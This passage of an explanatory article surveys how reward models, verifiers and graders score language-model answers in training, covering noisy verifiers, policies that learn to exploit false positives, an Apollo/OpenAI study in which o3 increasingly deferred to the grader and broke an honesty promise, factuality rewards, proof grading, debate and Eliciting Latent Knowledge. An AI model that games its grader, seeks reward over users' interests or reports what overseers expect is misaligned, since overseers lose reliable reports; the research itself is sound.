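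The second point has some merit, because reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about fifteen minutes and these raters had three. But even a hurried rater can look up a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the story. The argument also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, and the paper mentions neither choice.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The human measurements still show that people approved many more wrong answers from these trained policies. But the reading experiments used a policy that couldn't know the answer and a reward model that couldn't check it, so they don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Some real uses of preference scores fit those conditions, but most don't.

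The programming result is more reliable. The software also truncated problem descriptions, but only the roughly 30% that were too long, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if their objections explained most of the effect. However, the training score for programming came from two unit tests, so the best surviving evidence that training misled people involves a weak verifier rather than a preference model. The critics also accept the general danger. It appeared in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, though the feedback there came from users rather than hired raters.

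### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules

A developer who wants correct answers might train the reward model on correctness labels. DeepSeek's researchers feared reward hacking even with such a model, so they used fixed rules for mathematics, code and logic when they trained R1.

*The Rise of Reasoning Models*, an RLHF Book lecture on R1 and its successors, lists the clean signal from mathematics and code among the reasons this kind of training now works, and contrasts it with the reward hacking of RLHF. The signal is less clean than that suggests, since the usual matchers reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi still consider rules a sound choice, because a matcher that rejects a correct answer withholds a deserved reward, whereas a language model that accepts a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it.

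Mistaken rejections still hurt the trained policy. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained with an ordinary rule-based matcher scored 51.8%, and one trained after the researchers had corrected the false negatives scored 54.5%. Policies also adapt to a strict matcher by learning the answer format it requires, which is fairly harmless.

The combination that Huang and colleagues tested, in which a model re-examines only the answers the matcher rejects, also helped in training, adding 2.3 points but taking 25.7% more time. When they trained a policy on the verdicts of a fine-tuned model that wrote out its reasoning, the training reward began to diverge from true correctness at around step 450. This didn't happen with a verifier that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning.

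### The factor J

How much harm an error does in training depends heavily on whether it is random. Suppose a verifier accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and that within each group its mistakes don't depend on what the answer looks like.

R1's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of answers to each question, gives each a reward and subtracts the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and the rest less likely. If a share p of the answers is correct, the average reward is about f + (t − f)p. Subtracting it leaves

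correct answer: (t − f)(1 − p)
wrong answer: −(t − f)p.

With a perfect verifier the same two numbers would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the whole signal by t − f, which is the same as

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

The verifier from the earlier example accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.5. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, a correct answer earns 0.4 instead of 0.8 and a wrong one loses 0.1 instead of 0.2. The policy still moves in the right direction, at half the speed. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which adds a further factor.)

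The same verifier's false positives do much less harm in training than in best-of-n, where they capped accuracy at 40% however many answers the user drew. In best-of-n, a single wrong answer that passes by chance can be selected, whereas in training such errors average out over thousands of updates, provided they really are random.

If J is zero, the verifier accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, and the model can't learn from it. If J is negative, training pushes the model towards wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation broadly followed this pattern. But J alone doesn't determine the result, even when the errors are random. At the same J of 0.3, training with a verifier that made mostly false negatives led to a score of 16.0, and training with one that made mostly false positives led to 14.6, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

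A slower policy doesn't always catch up. When training penalizes drift from the starting model, J affects the policy's final accuracy as well as how fast it learns. By the formula at the start of this section, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β), so a verifier with J = 0.5 has the same effect as a perfect one with double the penalty. If β is 0.25 and the policy starts at 20% correct, a perfect verifier takes it to 93% and a verifier with J = 0.5 takes it to 65%, and more training won't close the gap. Without the penalty, both policies would eventually approach 100%.

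### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

The most encouraging results on random errors come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small language model, on 374 short Python exercises and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each time the model made a group of attempts at an exercise, there was a fixed chance that all the pass and fail results in that group were flipped. They evaluated the model on 90 other exercises with uncorrupted tests.

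With no corruption, the average reward late in training was 0.890. It stayed within one point of that for corruption rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially from 40%. The margin of error is wider than these differences. At 20% corruption, the true effect could be between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues explicitly decline to name a safe error rate, but other papers have quoted 15% from this work as if it were safe.

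The kind of corruption they chose is also unusually gentle. Inverting a whole group reverses the signal exactly, so if that happens a fraction q of the time, the average signal is 1 − 2q of the true one, which is J again. The order of the answers within a group is either right or completely backwards. Flipping individual results scrambles the order instead, and did more damage at the same rate of 10%:

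| What the corruption flips | Final reward, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 |
| All of one program's results | 0.863 |
| Single results | 0.852 |

Some of these rows come from only two runs. The policy lost a quarter of a point whenever it failed to put its code in the required format, and the researchers added no noise to that penalty. Part of the improvement under heavy noise may therefore come from better formatting.

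In their most realistic experiment, a language model replaced the unit tests by predicting whether each one would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of what was correct, but a larger share of what the smaller one accepted was wrong. This looks like over-optimization, although a single run with each judge can't establish the cause.

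Other experiments give a less reassuring picture of imperfect verifiers, and most of the disagreement comes from the type of error. Gupta and Joshi's survey contains these cases:

| Error in the verifier | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed rewards on 40% of mathematics questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Reversed rewards on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
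| Wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, 10% of labels | Not specified in the survey | A loss of 1.5 points over five mathematics tests |
| The same for all labels | Not specified in the survey | A loss of 9.8 points |
| Acceptance of wrong answers with a feature the policy can add at will | A small model on arithmetic | 0.6% correct, against 85.6% without errors |

In the first row, J was only 0.2, but the policy still learned nearly everything it would have learned from a perfect verifier. In the second, the policy failed despite a better J of 0.4, so the policy matters as well as the verifier. In other experiments, random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for drifting, but lacked the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about six points.

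If the reference answers contain a mistake that the policy already tends to make, the verifier rewards that mistake every time, so the errors don't average out as random ones do. Methods that correct for random errors failed on such labels even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with rewards assigned at random, which doesn't fit the theory because J is zero for such rewards. It improved by 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. One possible explanation is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Others have proposed that the training method amplifies behaviors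 Qwen already had, and the question is still open. Under either explanation, the result is a reason to be careful with this literature, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model.

### False positives that a policy can learn

The formula for J assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers, rejects ordinary wrong ones and always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, which makes up 1% of what the policy writes. At the start it accepts only 1 in 80 wrong answers. J is 0.79, which looks excellent. The formula from the start of the section, with the chance of acceptance as the score, gives this:

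| Penalty weight β | Before training | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 83% | 73% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Wrong answers of the accepted kind | 1% | 11% | 27% | 73% | 99.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.3% | 65% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

Training works very well for a while. Then the policy shifts to the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts, because that answer earns a reward every time, while a correct answer earns one only 80% of the time. The verifier doesn't change, but its false positive rate rises from about 1% to nearly 100% because the policy has stopped writing the wrong answers that the verifier can catch.

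False negatives matter here too. If the verifier accepted every correct answer, the two kinds of answer would earn the same reward, their ratio would stay at 20 to 1, and accuracy would level off at about 95% instead of collapsing. But this only helps on questions that the policy can solve. On a question it never gets right, only the faulty kind earns a reward, and at β = 0.2 its share would grow from 1% to 60%. Because the policy uses the same parameters for all questions, it may then start giving faulty answers to questions that it could have solved.

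Controlled experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey show a similar pattern. Researchers built false positives into an arithmetic checker, and the damage depended on how often the policy already produced the wrongly accepted feature and how much it gained by doing so. One false positive caused the fall to 0.6% in the table above, and another held accuracy at 64.3%. A third earned a reward only half the time, less often than a correct answer did, and the policy didn't exploit it.

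Similar failures occur with verifiers that nobody sabotaged. In one experiment with a language model as the judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on scores for individual reasoning steps fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. Rule-based verifiers can also fail. When a logic checker tested only the predicted labels, and not the rule behind them, its reward diverged from the true reward from about step 250.

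A verifier's accuracy before training isn't enough to predict whether such a failure will happen. One step-scoring model had withstood deliberate attacks but still failed when a policy was trained against it. A verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Accuracy does roughly indicate whether training will help or hurt. In one study, judges that were right 81% of the time or less left the policy worse than it started, and those that were right 92% of the time or more improved it.

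### Weak tests that did little harm

But some persistent false positives cause no trouble. Zhang, whose audit of wrong programs that pass appeared earlier, ran the most careful test of errors that occur naturally in a test suite. Zhang trained one group of policies on the original tests for 250 MBPP exercises and another on the extra tests that EvalPlus generated, kept everything else the same, and preregistered the analysis.

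After 400 steps, the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new exercises, the policy trained on the extra tests was ahead by only 0.2 points, and the analysis rules out an average advantage of more than about 0.75 points. The share of reward going to wrong programs didn't grow during training. Models without this training already wrote the same wrong programs, which suggests that the tests rewarded existing mistakes rather than causing new ones.

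The simple calculation suggests a possible reason. A correct program nearly always passes these tests, so a wrong program that passes earns no more than a correct one. The gaps in the tests also differ between exercises. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to reuse.

The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale. A more capable policy might find a pattern that these models missed. Still, the experiment undercuts any rule that a verifier with known false positives is useless for training. Sampling only 16 programs per exercise before training and comparing their results on the two sets of tests predicted which exercises would produce the most false rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those rewards.

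Defenses against errors that a policy can exploit are less mature. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tried such a defense during training, each on a single task or a few models. In one setting, retraining a judge to reject the wrong answers it had been accepting prevented all eight of the collapses that researchers had seen, but a new search soon found other wrong answers that it accepted. When researchers consulted a trusted checker every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to consult it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the faulty answers.

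It therefore helps to keep a second, better check out of the training loop and plot its results beside the training reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's two error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. In the invented example, the reward would have looked healthy throughout, even as the false positive rate rose from 1% to almost 100%.

### Does training teach a model to look for the grader?

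In the cases described so far, the policy repeats behavior that earned a reward, which it can do without having learned that a scorer exists. A more capable model might infer that it is being scored and aim for a high score, which would let it exploit scorer errors it had never encountered in training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, and either can occur without the other. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on its unit tests but refrains because it expects a grader to notice. That model behaves as intended, but for the wrong reason. Conversely, a boat in a video game that circles endlessly to collect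 points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that seeks reward behaves the same way as one that tries to do what the developer wants. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what users prefer. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. For the second copy, they swapped the two styles. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ in a predictable way, and the size of the difference measures how much the model defers to the grader.

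The grader's preferences must conflict with the users'. If the documents described only the grader's preferences, a model might switch style because it assumed that users shared them or, as OpenAI notes, because the documents made that style more salient. The researchers first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

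They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, though this trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The model's choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

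In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | When it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 9% matters as much as the 87%, because a developer whose grader did reward honesty would have seen the late model keep its word more reliably than the early one, and the scores would not have shown that this honesty depended on the grader. In a separate experiment, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

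For someone choosing between a preference score and a verifier, this means a more accurate scorer only partly solves the problem. It leaves a reward-seeking model fewer errors to exploit, but it can't distinguish that model from one that aims for the right answer, because both receive the same reward. Højmark and colleagues expect the two models to behave differently when the grader is flawed or absent, with the reward-seeking model aiming for what looks correct.

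The evidence comes from coding tasks and mostly from one training run, on versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. The researchers also can't rule out that something in the invented documents favored the grader. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, they leave open whether telling a model during training that the unintended behavior is allowed would slow the trend, but they doubt that this would stop it.

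*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and didn't find the shift towards the grader. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that every model trained on a verifier becomes a reward-seeker. Vigji published the code, the documents and every output, so others can check the Olmo result, unlike the o3 result.

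## Scoring answers that have no ready-made check

Most of the results on training come from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. People also ask language models for biographies, legal summaries, medical explanations and proofs in ordinary prose, and no test suite covers those. A preference model is the easy substitute because it returns a score for any text.

VerifyBench gives an idea of how much accuracy that substitution loses. For each question, Yan and colleagues had reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect response without seeing the reference answer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 93.3% on RewardBench, picked the correct response for only 63.5% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a much larger model built for mathematics, reached 78.0%.

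Better options rely on the grader's impression to different degrees. Comparing an answer with a known one relies on it very little, checking claims against sources relies on it more, and reading a proof to grade it relies on it a great deal.

### Comparing with a reference answer

Many questions have a known answer that no program can match reliably, because a correct response may word it differently. A language model that sees the reference answer can handle this. Its job is then to recognize that two answers mean the same thing, which is much easier than solving the problem. These are some of the VerifyBench results with and without the reference:

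| Judge | With the reference answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |

The smallest model with the reference answer was slightly more accurate than the largest model without it, so a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on reference answers before paying for a bigger judge.

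The remaining errors are concentrated in a few kinds of answer. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical responses correctly, but only 87.1% of those with several values and 78.1% of equations. Judges often rejected a correct list because its items were in a different order, or a correct formula because it wasn't simplified.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested verifiers on harder material, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They collected 200 answers on which Math-Verify, the rule-based matcher, and OpenAI's o3 gave opposite verdicts. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same label. o3 was right on 94% of these and Math-Verify on the other 6%. Because the sample contains only disagreements, these figures don't measure either verifier's overall accuracy, but they do show that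 o3 is nearly always right when the two disagree about this kind of answer.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, with three different verifiers. They used two sets of training problems. One had mostly numerical answers, and the other, the Principia Collection, had only complex mathematical objects as answers. The table gives the model's average score on a range of mathematics and science tests after each training run. Its average before training was 13.3.

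| Verifier used in training | Mostly numerical answers | Mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a small model trained for verification | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference when the training problems had numerical answers. But when the answers were mathematical objects, training with general-verifier made the policy worse. Its score fell from 12.5% to 0.4% even on the AIME 2024 competition, whose answers are plain numbers.

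Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even a slightly imperfect verifier can spoil training, but "slightly" understates general-verifier's errors. On the 168 disputed answers, general-verifier agreed with people 83% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 95%. The published precision and recall imply that general-verifier accepted 14 of the 93 wrong answers, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 2. A policy that learned to produce the kind of wrong answer general-verifier accepts would collapse in this way, though the paper doesn't establish that this happened.

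The reference answers in the Principia Collection also came from a model. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems and attempted each one eight times, and the researchers kept an answer if at least five attempts agreed on it. If the model makes the same mistake in five or more attempts, that mistake becomes the reference answer. The training evidently worked anyway, but these answers are weaker evidence of what is correct than answers from a textbook or an expert.

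Some developers avoid the matching problem by turning open questions into multiple-choice ones, but this changes what the test measures. On one set of mathematics and engineering problems, o3 answered 69.1% correctly when it could see the options and 57.2% without them. Models can work backwards from the options, which they can't do when a real user asks an open question.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

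A three-paragraph biography has no single reference answer, but it consists of statements that someone could look up. VeriScore, a widely used automatic factuality score, does this in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims that can be checked, such as "she was born in Lyon", and leaves out opinions and advice.
2. A program searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model reads the search results and decides whether they support the claim.

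If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, its factual precision is F/T. This score is much closer to a verifier than a judge's overall impression is, because people can contest each verdict by looking at the evidence. The verdicts can still be wrong, because a search can miss the page that supports a true claim or return a page that wrongly supports a false one.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this check as a training reward. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so they ran its steps in parallel and got the time below five seconds. The checking alone occupied 32 high-end graphics processors. Their reward for an answer in the right format was

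F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. B is meant to keep the answer relevant. It is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

The extra terms are needed because precision alone rewards saying little. An answer with five claims, all correct, scores 5/6, or 0.83. One with 40 correct claims and 10 wrong ones scores 40/51, or 0.78, though many readers would find it more useful. Adding a claim lowers the expected precision whenever the claim is less likely to be right than the rest of the answer, so the safest policy for a model is to state only the claims it is surest of.

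The effect appeared before reinforcement learning began. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each question and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The fine-tuning also taught the model a new format, which may explain part of the drop.

Reinforcement learning then went wrong in a less obvious way. These are the final averages on six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

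| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

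According to the paper's introduction, a reward for precision makes answers much shorter, but in this table it led to more supported claims and less relevant answers. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A claim checker would not penalize that answer. Rewarding detail as well made the problem worse, and only the relevance term, which is a judgment of preference, brought the win rate back above 50%.

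Even in the best case, nearly a third of the claims remained unsupported. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues skipped human checks of the answers because of the cost, which earlier work had put at about $4 per answer.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, and the answer earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts them and 0 otherwise. In theory, this creates an even stronger incentive to say little. "I don't know" always earns 1, and if each claim is independently right with probability 0.9, an answer with one claim is free of errors 90% of the time, compared with 35% for an answer with ten.

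The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy from collapsing into short, uninformative answers. In one experiment, the policy learned to give such answers when the penalty was weak, and tripling the penalty prevented this. After training, Qwen3-8B's biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so nearly everything it dropped was wrong. On a set of short factual questions where it was allowed to abstain, it abstained 55% of the time, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 22% to 40%.

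For comparison, the same study tested an impression-based reward, in which a language model judge rated the overall quality of each answer from 0 to 10. Training with this reward raised the share of false or unsupported claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

How good these results look depends on how a test treats brevity. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, retested both rewards with a score that also counts detail. It combines precision P with R, the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, up to a maximum of 1. The score is 2PR/(P + R). If 40 claims are expected, the five-claim answer from before scores only 0.22, and the one with 40 right and 10 wrong scores 0.89. The averages over five sets of questions were:

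| Model | Before training | Claim-by-claim reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

For the two smaller Qwen models, the gain in precision and the loss of detail presumably cancelled out. Llama clearly improved. Luo and colleagues were proposing a rival method and ran these comparisons themselves, so the figures may understate how well the two rewards can work. Their method, which scored 69.1 with Qwen3-8B, trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then to leave the unreliable parts out of its answer.

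Measuring what an answer leaves out is harder than checking what it contains, because someone has to decide which facts belong in it. This score uses a fixed number of expected claims, which is crude. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead rewards the policy for covering a checklist of relevant, verified facts that the original model could state.

For short answers, a simpler method shows how much a model loses by declining to answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* ranks a model's answers by its stated confidence and plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. The error rate alone isn't enough to compare models, because one that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time may be more useful than one that answers a tenth of the questions and is wrong 2% of the time.

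Checking each claim separately misses some errors. A biography can be accurate sentence by sentence and still mislead by omitting a fraud conviction or wrongly implying that one event caused another. In a proof, each step must follow from earlier steps or from the assumptions, so checking each statement against sources isn't enough.

### Grading proofs against a rubric

Few people write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so someone usually has to read and grade them. Mathematics competitions grade proofs using a reference solution and a marking scheme that assigns points to each step. Developers would like language models to do the grading, and several recent studies compare model graders with experts.

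In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five language models attempt 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven model graders then marked the same proofs. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows for small flaws in the writing. The table below shows the results for three of the model graders. Its two approximate figures are calculated from the other figures in their rows and the experts' pass rate.

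| Grader | Proofs passed | Passed when experts failed the proof | Failed when experts passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because the many good proofs it wrongly failed were offset by bad ones it wrongly passed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best grader overall, but experts would pass only about 83% of the proofs it approves, compared with 68% of all proofs. They would therefore fail roughly one in six of the proofs it approves.

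The graders' mistakes varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 too high, while in complex analysis several graders were harsher than the experts, who allowed routine steps to go unstated. Two of the weaker graders, but not GPT-5.2 Pro, also gave higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

A natural remedy is a more detailed rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter one, which penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof, and the correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that rubrics have little effect on a model grader. But the experts had graded with the original rubric, so a grader that followed the stricter one faithfully should have agreed with them less. The small change suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro mostly did not apply the extra instruction. The test doesn't show whether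 a better description of what the experts wanted would have helped.

A marking scheme and a reference solution seem to help most models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs to make 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which experts graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 if two graders always give the same mark and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. A two-point gap counts four times as heavily as a one-point gap. Two experts had a kappa of 0.76 and were within a point of each other on 85% of the solutions. The model graders stayed below 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

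A few small models did worse with the extra material, apparently because they couldn't follow the reference solution. Many graders also marked too leniently. Gemini 3 Pro's marks averaged 1.4 points too high on a scale of seven.

Ospanov and colleagues got some of the same models to grade more accurately by changing the procedure. Their method has the model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each argument is, returning more often to marks that look promising or that it has rarely tried. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.45 with a majority vote over 16 attempts to 0.63 with this method, and its overmarking fell to 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four models compared, kappa rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method needs a reference solution. The test used only 48 proofs, so even large differences are uncertain. Stronger models now exist and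 would probably grade better.

Much higher figures reported for model graders usually measure something else. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader marked 840 solutions by 14 language models. Its average mark for each model had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' average on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The grader is therefore good for ranking models, but these correlations are much weaker evidence of how well it marks a single proof. Errors in both directions cancel in an average, and a grader that gave every proof one point too many would still have a correlation of 1. The paper recommends keeping human graders for individual results.

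The experts aren't a perfect standard either. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained faulty logic. Some of them were grading outside their own specialty, which probably lowered the figures. Still, a model grader trained on such labels learns a good deal of individual judgment about whether the logic is sound, which is what matters most in a proof.

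### Helping raters find errors

When a person's judgment is the only label available, the remaining option is to improve that judgment. As described earlier, crowdworkers who had gone through an error checklist gave scores that tracked errors more closely. A language model can help in a similar way by writing a critique of each answer that points out possible mistakes.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI gave people model-written critiques of summaries. These people found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, including flaws that others had planted to mislead them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and trained a critic model to find them. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported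 bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

Finding more flaws doesn't always make a rater more accurate, because a convincing complaint about a correct answer can lead the rater to reject it. Debate is meant to address this by having two models, or two people, argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do picks one. This should work if lies are easier to expose than to defend.

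Most tests of debate use long stories that the debaters have read and the judge has not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters who could show the judge quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time. Judges with no help were right 60% of the time, but they had seen none of the story, so the 28-point difference includes the value of the quotations.

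Quotations from the text may help a judge more than the debaters' arguments do. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help readers answer the questions, but relevant passages from the text did. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker language models as judges. Debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed on mathematics, coding and other tasks where the debaters and the judge had the same information.

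That is a serious limitation for scoring, because a rater who can't follow a proof can usually see all of it but lacks the skill to judge it. On present evidence, a developer should use critiques and debate mainly to direct raters to something they can check, such as a line of code or a sentence in a source. The developer should also use questions with known answers to measure whether raters wrongly reject more correct answers as they find more errors.

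### When raters can't tell

All of these methods depend on a person or system making a correct final judgment. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) examines what happens when the model knows more than anyone who labels its answers. The paper is by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI honest.

In their example, an AI system operates the defenses of a vault with a diamond inside and is very good at predicting what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have worked this out while predicting the image, but the people watching see a diamond and think all is well. The goal is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

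They can train it only on cases that they can label. Two very different reporters would fit those labels:

- The direct translator reports what the system knows about the diamond.
- The human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera would believe and reports that.

The two give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, but they differ when the camera misleads people, which is when an honest report matters most.

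More labels of the same kind can't separate them. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the translator after seeing the labels are the odds beforehand multiplied, for each label, by the ratio

P(label | translator) / P(label | simulator).

When people are right, both reporters predict the label equally well, so every likelihood ratio is 1. Even a million such labels do not change the odds between the two reporters, and which one training produces depends on which is easier to find.

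Mistaken labels also push training toward the simulator. If 1% of 100,000 labels are wrong because the camera fooled the labellers, the simulator still matches all of them, while the translator disagrees with 1,000, so the training loss favors the simulator. Something similar happened on the hard problem earlier, where 55% of raters chose the polished wrong answer. A preference model is trained to be a human simulator by design, and by the same argument a learned verifier can become one too if its correctness labels come from people's judgments.

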